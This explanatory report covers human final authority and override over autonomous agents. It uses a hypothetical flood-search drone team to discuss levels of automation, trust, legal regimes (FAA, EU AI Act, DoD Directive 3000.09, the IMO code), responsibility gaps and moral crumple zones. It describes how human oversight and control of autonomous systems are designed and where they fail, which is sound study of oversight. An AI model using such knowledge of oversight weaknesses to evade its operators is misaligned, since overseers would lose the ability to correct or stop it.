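# Human final authority and override in human-autonomy teams

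## What final authority means in a team of people and autonomous agents

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous agents whose tasks depend on each other and serve a common goal. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction, such as a drone that plans its own search route or a program that works through a customer's complaint. The operator is the person who directs and supervises the agents while they work. Authority is the right to make or change a decision, as set by the system's design or by rules. In many teams the operator has final authority, which means that the operator's decision prevails when the operator and an agent disagree. The operator overrides an agent by replacing, blocking or stopping its decision or action.

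Aviation was early to face the question of whether people or machines should have final authority. Long-distance fliers considered autopilots essential by the 1930s, and by 1991 a single airliner could carry well over 100 computers and microprocessors, according to *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) by Charles Billings of NASA. Designers of cars, weapons, robots and software agents now face the same question.

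In a hypothetical flood, one operator supervises eight drones searching a town. The drones mark buildings as clear, choose their routes, and descend to drop supplies to people they have found. The operator sees their positions and camera images on a screen and can overrule any of them. If a drone wrongly marks a building as clear, nobody looks there again and someone may stay trapped. A poor route wastes flying time. A descent over a crowded roof brings spinning rotors close to people.

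### Teams and tools

A person who steers one drone with a joystick is using a tool, because the person makes every decision. The eight search drones are closer to team members, because the operator's next action depends on which buildings they have cleared, and where each drone flies depends on what the operator and the other drones have done.

*Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2022 review by Thomas O'Neill and colleagues, covers 76 empirical studies of people working interdependently with agents that have some autonomy and a role of their own. McNeese, one of the reviewers, listed the criteria for such a team in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*: two or more members who work interdependently towards a common goal, including at least one autonomous agent with a unique role and a significant degree of agency.

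The line is blurry, and not everyone draws it there. Billings classed automation as a tool or resource, but allowed that it might learn and then proceed independently. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 scoping review, reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration that also involves social bonding, which would exclude the drones. People who work with AI also tend to see it as a subordinate rather than a true teammate, according to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a May 2026 review.

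An autonomous agent can be a team member rather than a tool even when a human has final authority and can always cancel its decisions. Members of a team can differ in rank so long as their tasks depend on each other. An airline captain, for example, can take the controls from the co-pilot at any time, but the co-pilot is still part of the team.

### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

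Final authority is easy to confuse with control, ability or responsibility. Flemisch and colleagues (2012), who worked largely on automated vehicles, distinguished the four concepts. Ability is having the means or skill, including resources such as time, to perceive a situation, select an adequate action and carry it out. Authority is what an actor is allowed to do, and the designer usually settles it in advance. Control is actually influencing events, by perceiving, choosing and acting, so that they go the way the actor prefers. Responsibility is the legal, organisational or moral duty to answer for an outcome, which people assign beforehand and judge afterwards.

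Authority can be divided into control authority, which is the right to carry out a certain share of the task, and change authority, which is the right to change those shares. An operator can therefore leave nearly all of the control to the agents and still have final authority, as long as the operator keeps a change authority that no agent can cancel.

For each actor and each part of the task, Flemisch and colleagues wanted the concepts to stand in a fixed order:

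responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Anyone held responsible for a decision should have had the authority to make it, and anyone given that authority should have the means to make the decision. In this account, the extreme violation is automation that does the whole task while the human keeps all the responsibility.

A car from HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, shows how control, ability, authority and responsibility can be held by different parties. When the car detects an emergency in which the driver cannot react quickly enough, the automation takes over and brakes. At that moment the automation has the control and the ability. The driver has almost no ability, because there is no time, but keeps the authority to take the car back. The designers deliberately accepted this inconsistency because liability law and vehicle regulation at the time required that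 a driver could always override. Responsibility is commonly divided between the developers, who answer for whether the machine behaves correctly by the standards of the day, and the driver, who answers for using it correctly.

The search operator can end up in the same position as the driver, even without an emergency. While eight drones mark buildings, an operator studying the camera picture from one of them has authority over all eight but can judge only that one at that moment.

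### The doctrine that the human must have the last word

Engineers usually state the doctrine as "the human must have final authority over the automation". Inagaki and Sheridan quote this wording in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012) and hold that whether the doctrine is correct depends on the context. They cite David Woods (1989) and Billings (1997) for the underlying idea that people are in command. Woods's paper concerned experience from industries outside aviation. It appeared in *Flight deck automation* (1989), Norman and Orlady's proceedings of an August 1988 workshop held by NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry.

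Billings argued in 1991 that the human operator must be in command because the operator bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. US aviation rules give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Billings's 1997 book is usually cited for this argument.

He then derived several further requirements:

- To command effectively, the pilot must have an active part in the operation, whether by flying or by managing the people and machines that fly.
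- To be involved, the pilot needs a continuing flow of information.
- The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
- The automation must be predictable, or the pilot will not recognise a failure.
- The automation must also monitor the pilot, who can fail too.
- Each party must know what the other intends.

Most of Billings's tests concern information, which people tend to leave out when they repeat only his main principle. A pilot who has full legal authority to overrule the autopilot but doesn't know what it is doing would fail most of them. In his 1997 book, Billings linked the main problems of aviation automation to its complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity, each of which makes it harder for a pilot to stay informed.

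His second argument was about capability. Aircraft fail in ways that no designer foresaw, and he cited the catastrophic engine failure of a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. People can pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and form abstractions. Computers, he wrote, could learn and respond to new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains. He was describing the machines of 1991, so the claim needs fresh evidence for every new kind of agent. The argument from responsibility is less dated. It supports giving authority to whoever answers for the flight, but it doesn't settle whether one person should answer for all of it.

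Practice never fully matched the doctrine. Billings himself described airliners whose electronic flight controls prevented pilots from flying outside predetermined limits. The doctrine still spread, and the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human-factors design standard, cites Billings for the rule that designers should automate to support the user and never merely because the technology exists. Work on agents that run on large language models takes much the same position. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, holds that agents must remain under human supervision and defer complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts.

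### Consent, veto, stop and takeover

An operator can hold final authority in several ways, and the main difference between them is what happens if the operator does nothing.

Under consent, the agent acts only after the operator approves. A drone that has found people on a roof hovers above them and waits for approval to descend. Under veto, the agent acts unless the operator objects within a set time, so the drone announces its descent, counts down and then descends. A stop halts an action already under way. In a takeover, the operator takes direct control and flies the drone down manually, which leaves little attention for the other seven drones.

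An agent needs a fallback state to enter when somebody stops it or when its request for consent goes unanswered. A drone, for example, could hover or return home. If the HAVEit car could not hand over to the driver in time, it brought itself to a safe stop and stayed there until the driver took over.

The standard scale for ordering such arrangements goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators. The scale has ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the version later researchers usually give.

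| Level | What the computer does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and act alone; a takeover leads here |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow it or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Consent |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for objections, then acts | Veto |
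| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Stop or take over, if time remains |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The same, for an operator who thinks to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it chooses to | The same, for an operator who happens to notice |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | Nothing |

Humans can formally keep final authority up to level 9, but in practice it weakens quickly above level 6. This is because the operator learns of a decision only once the agent has begun to carry it out, and some actions, such as dropping a supply crate, cannot be undone. One drone can also work at several levels at once. It might need the operator's consent to descend, let the operator veto marking a building, and only report its routes.

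Three terms describe a person's position relative to the agent's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the agent cannot complete an action without the person's decision. A person is on the loop when the agent acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. A person is out of the loop when the agent acts and the person cannot intervene.

Human-factors researchers also call operators "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what the system is doing, which can happen even to someone whose official role is on the loop. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a kind of job where one would expect this to happen, with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

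### What the levels leave out

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Coactive Design* that scales of this kind focus on the agent's autonomy and neglect how the parties depend on each other. They divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, the capacity to manage a task without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside constraint while doing it. One drone may fly well by itself but need approval for every move, while another may be free to choose its routes but choose them badly. The ten levels track self-directedness, so they do not distinguish a competent agent from an incompetent one. A single level also does not fit an agent that is self-directed in one task and closely supervised in the next.

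Their alternative starts from interdependence, meaning that what one party does depends on what the other does, and usually vice versa. They compare it to music, where a solo and a duet may share the same notes but the players go about them differently. An agent fit for joint work must have some awareness of the interdependence, be designed for it, and be able to support it. This last requirement is reciprocal. If the operator needs to know a drone's status, the drone must be able to report it. If the operator can help with navigation, the navigation program must accept outside guidance. Override also depends on this kind of match, since an operator can correct an agent only where the agent can accept correction.

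Two versions of the flood search could both be at level 6 for routes, yet the operator's job would be much harder in the second. In the first, each drone keeps to its own streets, so a veto affects only that drone. In the second, the drones divide up the town as they go, so a veto on one route leaves a gap. Two neighbouring drones then propose new routes to fill it, and the operator has two more proposals to check before the countdown ends.

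Some evidence suggests that these teams are weak at coordination. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, an October 2026 review that draws here on work with remotely piloted aircraft, reports that human-autonomy teams score significantly lower than all-human teams on coordinated awareness of their situation. It attributes the gap to artificial agents that fail to anticipate and coordinate, especially when something unexpected happens. The level of automation alone would not have predicted this gap. The scale is still useful for the narrower purpose of specifying who acts when the operator stays silent, which a designer has to settle for every decision.

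### Trust, reliance and two kinds of mistake

Whether operators use their final authority well depends partly on their trust in the agent, meaning their expectation that it will do well. Trust differs from reliance, which is the act of leaving a decision or task to the agent. Operators under-trust an agent when they trust it less than its reliability warrants, and over-trust it when they trust it more. For example, an operator who has little trust in a drone that misreads every second roof is trusting it the right amount.

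Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use a parallel pair of terms for behaviour. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the underuse of automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their potential benefits.

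Too much trust in automation often leads to misuse, and too little to disuse, but how much operators rely on it doesn't always match how much they trust it. Parasuraman and Riley listed mental workload and risk alongside trust as influences on use, and found that large individual differences make use hard to predict. An operator who doubts a drone's "clear" report may let it stand because three other drones need a response. Another may trust the drone completely but still check, because the rules require a human to look before a building comes off the list. The number of overrides therefore measures reliance and is, on its own, weak evidence about trust.

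Override mistakes also come in two kinds. In a wrong override, the operator overrules an agent that was right, for instance by sending a drone back to a school it had correctly cleared. In a missed override, the operator lets an agent's wrong decision stand, for instance by accepting a map that shows a house as empty when a family is in the attic. Under-trust makes wrong overrides more likely, and over-trust makes missed overrides more likely. An operator whose trust is exactly right will still occasionally make both mistakes, because a reliable drone is sometimes wrong and a camera picture can mislead them.

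## Deciding which decisions a person must answer for

Somebody has to settle which decisions an operator answers for, and which of those also need the operator's approval, before the operator can make a wrong override or miss a necessary one. Responsibility and approval don't always go together. The fire service running the flood search could make one officer answerable for everything the eight drones do and still let the drones choose every route. It could also require the officer to approve each route without making anyone clearly answerable if a family drowns in a building that a drone marked as clear.

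The law fixes part of the answer in advance, so a designer does best to start there.

### What four legal regimes require

Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3) is the oldest and shortest of the four rules. The pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break other rules in the same part as far as the emergency requires, but must send the FAA a written report if the agency requests one. The rule doesn't mention automation or list any controls the pilot must have, so an airliner can comply even if its electronic flight controls block certain commands. Part 107 of the regulations repeats this wording for small drones and adds that the remote pilot must be able to direct the aircraft so that it stays within the rules. It also normally limits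 a remote pilot to one drone at a time, so a US version of the flood search would need a waiver.

The EU AI Act of 2024 starts from the other end, with what a human overseer must be able to do. Its Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

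- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties fall on the provider and the organisation. Article 14 does not make the overseer answer for the outcome, so the overseer's position is nearly the reverse of the pilot's.

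Article 14 goes further in one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. If the search drones matched survivors' faces against a database, the fire service might need two operators just to confirm matches. Without face matching, the drones would count as high-risk only if they fell under one of the Act's listed uses, such as setting priorities for emergency crews, or under its rules for regulated products.

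None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The central rule of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is that the design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may exercise that judgement before launch. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, a definition the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the first version came out in 2012. Only the subclass of "operator-supervised" weapons must give the operator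 a way to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. For most other autonomous weapons, the safeguard is an earlier review by senior officials, held before development and again before the forces receive the weapon. Any weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But a weapon that picks its own targets after activation has no human in the loop in the ordinary sense. The official also claimed that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command rather than the software, which fits the directive's text better.

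The directive may soon change. It was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. No announcement of a revised directive is known as of early October, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for using the update to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse operator-supervised weapons with the other classes.

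The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code, which appears in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), covers cargo ships but not warships. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, and all its provisions use "should". Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 Summary Report* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version.

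The code combines the pilot's rule with something like Article 14. Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and can intervene when necessary. The company's safety procedures should maintain the master's "overriding authority". Everyone who manages the ship's operation, on board or from a remote centre, should be able to supervise the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it. The code defines override as taking over control, which this report calls a takeover.

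The IMO code also covers the operator's ability, which section 91.3 leaves out. Crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume responsibility, and should always be able to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task". It is hard to see how one person supervising several ships could meet that standard. The code partly allows for this difficulty. If a company adds a second ship to a remote centre approved for one, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. Ships should also log enough data to reconstruct their automated decisions and keep it for at least 30 days, which matters to anyone who later has to answer for those decisions.

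All four regimes put people in charge, but none requires a person to consent to every action. Section 91.3 holds a person responsible for the whole flight. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement about the use of force, but it requires a way to stop an engagement only in some weapons. Article 14 and the IMO code come closest to requiring that a person can override any decision, but both allow the agent to act first. A designer who sends every drone decision to the operator for approval goes further than any of these rules require, and may make them harder to satisfy, because an operator with hundreds of requests to answer does not have ample time for any of them.

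### Pilots can delegate authority but not responsibility

Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued at a 2026 forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics that the rule for pilots is poorly matched to the design of modern automation (Aerospace America, 2026). A pilot, including a remote pilot, can delegate authority to the automation and revoke it, she said, but cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome. The automation is free to act in its own way, while the pilot, with an incomplete view of what is going on, has to notice subtle problems and take over at once, often in a situation that pilots rarely practise.

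In Flemisch and colleagues' ordering, responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. The pilot's authority still matches the responsibility, because the pilot can always revoke what was delegated, but the pilot's ability falls short. Pritchett's remedies therefore address ability rather than the legal rule. She said automation should report what it is doing and why, detect when it is close to its limits and ask for help, adapt to changing goals, and explain its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp quickly. Most automation cannot detect its own limits, she said, so its supervisor can only wait for something to go wrong and hope to intervene in time.

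She suggested giving automation some of the dull work, such as routine radio calls and wide system checks, while keeping pilots engaged and in practice at flying. According to the figures in her talk, technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually handle them routinely. In just over half of accidents, pilots cannot resolve a technical failure, but accident statistics leave out the times they succeed. These numbers are a reason to keep a capable person in command, but they don't show which of the automation's decisions that person should approve, since most of the work she described is coping with faults rather than vetting plans.

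Pritchett's principle describes how the aviation rule is written, but legislators can choose other rules. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (Gillespie, 2022) cites a review of automated vehicles by the Law Commissions of England and Scotland. The commissions considered levels of autonomy legally meaningless because a vehicle either drives itself or it doesn't. In their view, the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system should be responsible when the vehicle drives itself, and the driver should be responsible otherwise. The UK Parliament largely followed this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

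Gillespie proposed that in teams where people and machines keep reallocating tasks, one human, the Team Leader, be responsible for the team's actions. He derived a single requirement from the legal literature: an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. Including the supplier allows an inquiry to trace responsibility beyond the Team Leader.

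He then considered why a sensible person might refuse the post. If machines always respond the same way to the same input, a leader can reliably predict what an instruction will do and accept the consequences. Machine learning disrupts this in three places. A display that adapts to the leader may stop showing facts the leader needs in order to accept responsibility. A program that assigns tasks may learn to assign them differently, so the leader no longer chooses which machine does what. And a machine further down may change its behaviour in ways the programs above it do not account for.

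The Team Leader may also face financial consequences if the program that assigns tasks relies on unchecked internet searches and a court later decides that the information was clearly unsuitable.

Gillespie's solution is a hierarchy in which every unit, human or machine, has what he calls an authorised power: the range of actions it may carry out without referring to its superior, with everything else forbidden. Each unit works in the following way:

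1. It receives a task and checks that the task lies within its authorised power.
2. It generates several plans, predicts their consequences and ranks them.
3. It checks whether it has the authority to carry out the best plan, and if not, tries the next.
4. If it may not carry out any of them, it enters a fail-safe state and informs its superior.

Nobody can question every decision before the machine acts on it. Gillespie therefore added triggers that refer certain kinds of critical action to the Team Leader first. For example, a search drone could be authorized to fly anywhere in its sector above a minimum height, with a trigger that refers any descent near people to the Team Leader.

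The scheme makes responsibility much easier to trace, but its weak point is that Gillespie treats the combined limits on all the units as a limit on the whole team's behaviour. Two drones can both turn back early, within their own limits, and leave the street between them unsearched. Neither has exceeded its authority, so whoever set the limits answers for the gap. One of Gillespie's own examples also suggests that a single responsible leader will not suit every team. In that example, a care robot is leased by a health provider and the elderly person at home is Team Leader. If there were an accident, it would be odd for an inquiry to examine only the patient's responsibility.

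### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

The legal rules assume that it is fair to hold somebody responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias challenged this assumption in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame someone for an outcome only if that person knew enough about what was happening and could control it. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do after it has learned from new surroundings, and often its operator cannot either. Holding them responsible would be unjust, but blaming the machine would not be fitting either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

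Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people who have surrendered. Neither the programmers nor the officer who sent the weapon chose the target. The programmers may also have warned the buyer about its limits, and the more freely the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, so he considered using these weapons unethical.

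Both arguments set a demanding standard for responsibility, and many institutions use a looser one. A ship's master, for example, answers for the helmsman's steering without physically controlling it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguished several kinds of responsibility: deserving blame, being able to explain one's actions to others, answering to the public, and having a duty to prevent harm. Naming an officer for the flood search assigns the duty to prevent harm and gives the public someone to question. It cannot make the officer blameworthy for an error that nobody could have caught. The gap Matthias found is therefore real for blame, but it is no reason to leave the other kinds of responsibility unassigned.

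Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more constructive reply in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They extended an existing theory of free will to machines. In that theory, people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons and are properly their own. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
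- **Tracing:** an outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking concerns what the machine does. The fire service wants "clear" to mean that nobody is left inside. If a drone marks a building as clear whenever its heat camera finds nothing, and a metal roof blocks the heat, the drone's decision no longer follows the fire service's reasons. Tracing concerns people, and it fails if the developers know about metal roofs but not about the flood, while the operator knows the town but not about the fault.

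Neither condition requires an override. A drone that its operator can't interrupt for ten minutes could satisfy both, provided that it responds to the right reasons and an informed person is answerable for its use, while a drone with a stop button could fail both. The account divides the work of control among designers, managers and operators, which is an advantage but also makes compliance hard to check. Designers and commanders may have conflicting reasons, and the two conditions don't determine whose reasons the machine should track. It is also unclear how to measure tracking before something goes wrong. Under the tracing condition, an organisation in a hurry may look for "at least one person" and settle on whoever sits closest to the machine.

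### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for what happened despite having had little control over it. She named this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the person who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers.

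The first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, is an obvious test of which decisions a person must answer for. An Uber employee sat at the wheel of the company's car to intervene if necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the crash using the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, during which the employee had nothing to do except keep hands and feet hovering near the controls.

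| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver is looking down, allegedly at a phone |
| 5.6 | The car's system detects the pedestrian, and then classifies her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" over the next 4.1 seconds |
| 1.5 | The system first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | The system gives the driver its first warning |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the wheel |

Nobody can stop a car in 0.2 seconds, so the warning was useless for override. Uber's software was also designed to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid braking for false alarms. So far, the case closely fits Elish's description.

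The legal outcome fits it too, though less neatly than people often claim. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the driver and that Uber escaped all legal liability. The civil part of this claim is too strong, because Uber settled with relatives of the victim within weeks of the crash, although no court found it liable.

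Whether the driver was a scapegoat is harder to settle. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also listed contributing failures at Uber, including poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of the drivers, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. In Flemisch and colleagues' terms, the driver had some ability to prevent the death, but Uber had designed a job that steadily reduced that ability. Prosecutors charged only the driver, but a fair allocation would have made the driver answer for watching the road, and Uber for the late warning and for expecting hours of unbroken attention.

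Elish's argument counts against giving people responsibility without the means to exercise it, but not against naming a responsible person who has those means. An airline captain with time, information and working controls is not a crumple zone merely because the rules name the captain. A weaker objection to Elish is that operators will stop paying attention unless they face blame. The Tempe crash gives this objection little support, because the prospect of blame did not keep the driver's eyes on the road.

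### When oversight protects the system

Ben Green's criticism goes further than Elish's, since he doubts that adding a human overseer helps at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials were free to depart from its advice, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a human's presence makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame frontline staff.

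His claim about human performance is empirical, and measuring whether human correction improves results takes separate work. His claim about legitimacy can be true even where overseers catch some errors. If the fire service bought drones that fail under metal roofs and defended the purchase by saying that an operator can veto every mark, it would be using the operator to excuse a fault that the supplier ought to fix.

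One good reply to Green is that his findings may not carry over to some decisions in human-autonomy teams. He studied government algorithms, many of which predict something about a person, such as the risk of a new crime, and the overseer may learn the truth much later or never. A search operator who sees a drone descending towards a crowd has a plain reason to stop it and finds out at once what happened. Another good reply is that removing the human would not by itself expose the flawed system or give anyone harmed by it a person to appeal to. Green's own proposal accepts a version of this. It would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. The institution then bears the burden of proof, which it cannot meet by putting an operator's name on a form.

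Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to check how much an overseer can contribute, based on the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In their model, the human is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead the program to different results. The power to halt the program does not count. This gives three arrangements, which would look as follows in the drone team.

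- **Trivial monitoring:** there are no real queries. The drone picks a landing place, and the operator can only let it proceed or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** there is exactly one real query, at the end. The drone offers three landing places, and the operator's choice is the result.
- **Involved interaction:** there is more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. The operator mentions a power line, the drone revises its options, the operator asks about the wind, and so on.

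By this definition, consent and veto can both be trivial monitoring. An operator who can only approve or reject a finished plan adds no judgement to it, however carefully the designer placed the approval step. Chiodo and colleagues accept that such an operator may still prevent a disaster. But if a person is involved because the decision needs human judgement about whom to help first, the operator needs a choice of plans or a way to change them.

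According to the same work, the more the human and the machine interact, the more intermediate steps the machine has to present in a form people can follow, and the more chances the human has to correct them. But the result then depends on many contributions from both sides, which makes it harder to decide afterwards who was at fault. When the human only trivially monitors the machine, it is at least clear that the machine produced the plan. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and the attribution of legal responsibility unavoidable, and urge courts not to resolve it by making the human the default scapegoat.

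Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" claims too much. The mathematics shows that more queries create more possible paths through a computation, but this does not determine how a court must divide responsibility among the people involved. The law can name a ship's master in advance as the person who answers, without working out who contributed what. The trade-off does apply to blame, where contributions matter, but records can weaken it. A full log of a long exchange between operator and drone may explain what happened even though nobody could have predicted it, and the IMO code recommends logs of that sort for ships.

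### Sorting the drone team's decisions

These arguments support making a person answerable for each decision, but they support requiring prior approval for only some. A fire service could sort its drones' decisions in six steps.

1. For each kind of decision, write down the person or role-holder to whom an inquiry would turn. Include whoever set the drone's limits and whoever supplied the software.
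2. Check whether a law reserves the decision for a person, as Article 14 does for biometric matches.
3. Ask whether a wrong decision could seriously harm someone before anybody could reverse it, or whether the decision weighs one person's interests against another's. If so, provisionally require consent.
4. Estimate the harm from waiting for the operator. If it is likely to exceed the harm from a wrong decision, drop the consent requirement and narrow what the drone may do instead.
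5. If an error would stay correctable for a while, use a veto where the operator is likely to know something that the drone doesn't. Where the operator has no such advantage, an answerable person is enough.
6. Check that the operator will have the time, information and controls to use each consent or veto. If not, change the design or move the responsibility to someone who has the means.

The fourth step guards against assuming that requiring a person's consent has no downside. Chiodo and colleagues describe the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019. To avoid false callouts, fire alarms in France do not call the fire brigade automatically, so a person had to confirm the fire. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, phoned a guard. The guard had a six-minute climb to the attic and went up the wrong building. The brigade received the call more than 30 minutes after the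 fire was first detected.

Applied to the flood search, the steps give roughly this result:

| Decision | Arrangement | Ground | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend near people or drop supplies | Consent, with a choice of places | A rotor or crate can injure someone, and nobody can undo it | The operator for the choice, the supplier for the accuracy of the picture |
| Mark a building as clear for now | Veto | A later flight can correct the mark | The operator for marks with time to check, the supplier for known faults in detection |
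| End the search of a street | Consent | Nobody will look there again | The officer in charge of the search |
| Leave the approved search area | Consent | The drone would exceed its authorised power | The operator |
| Choose a route inside the area | Answerable person only | A poor route mostly costs flying time | Whoever set the route limits |
| Return home on a low battery | Answerable person only | Waiting could bring the drone down on someone | Whoever set the battery limit |

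Marking a building and ending the search of a street belong in different rows because a mark is provisional while drones are still flying over the street. Once they leave for good, every wrong mark on that street becomes permanent, so ending the search is worth delaying for the officer's consent. The officer should also see which marks were doubtful, or they will only be approving a list.

The sixth step may require the designer to start again. Suppose each of the eight drones marks a building every two minutes, so the operator receives a new mark every 15 seconds on average. If checking the pictures properly takes 20 seconds, the operator falls behind within the first minute, and most marks will stand only because the time to object ran out. An operator who had to answer for all of them would be in a moral crumple zone by design. The fire service could instead give the operator a veto over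 only the doubtful marks. If those are a quarter of the total, one arrives each minute and the operator has 40 seconds left for everything else. The remaining marks take effect without review, and the fire service answers for any mistakes among them because it chose the threshold for doubt.

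## Estimating whether human override will reduce errors

A fire service that lets its operator veto doubtful marks assumes that the operator will prevent more harm than they cause. This assumption may be wrong, because operators overrule agents that were right as well as those that were wrong. A designer therefore needs a reason to think the operator can do better than the agent on some decisions, and then an estimate of how often each kind of mistake will happen.

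### Limits that can justify an override

The most familiar reason to expect an override to reduce errors is that the agent is outside its operational design domain, the range of conditions it was built for. In the US Air Force's satellite research, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, warn that controllers trained by trial and error in simulation may fail once a spacecraft's situation differs from the training. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, look for such limits during design by asking how accurate the system is for each subgroup of inputs, whether a small change in the input changes the output, and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the domain. A fire service could fly its drones over different roofs, at night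 and in rain, and record a separate error rate for each condition, though it could never test every condition. Larwood and colleagues concede that a system may struggle to detect the edge of its domain and that validating such a domain is an open research problem.

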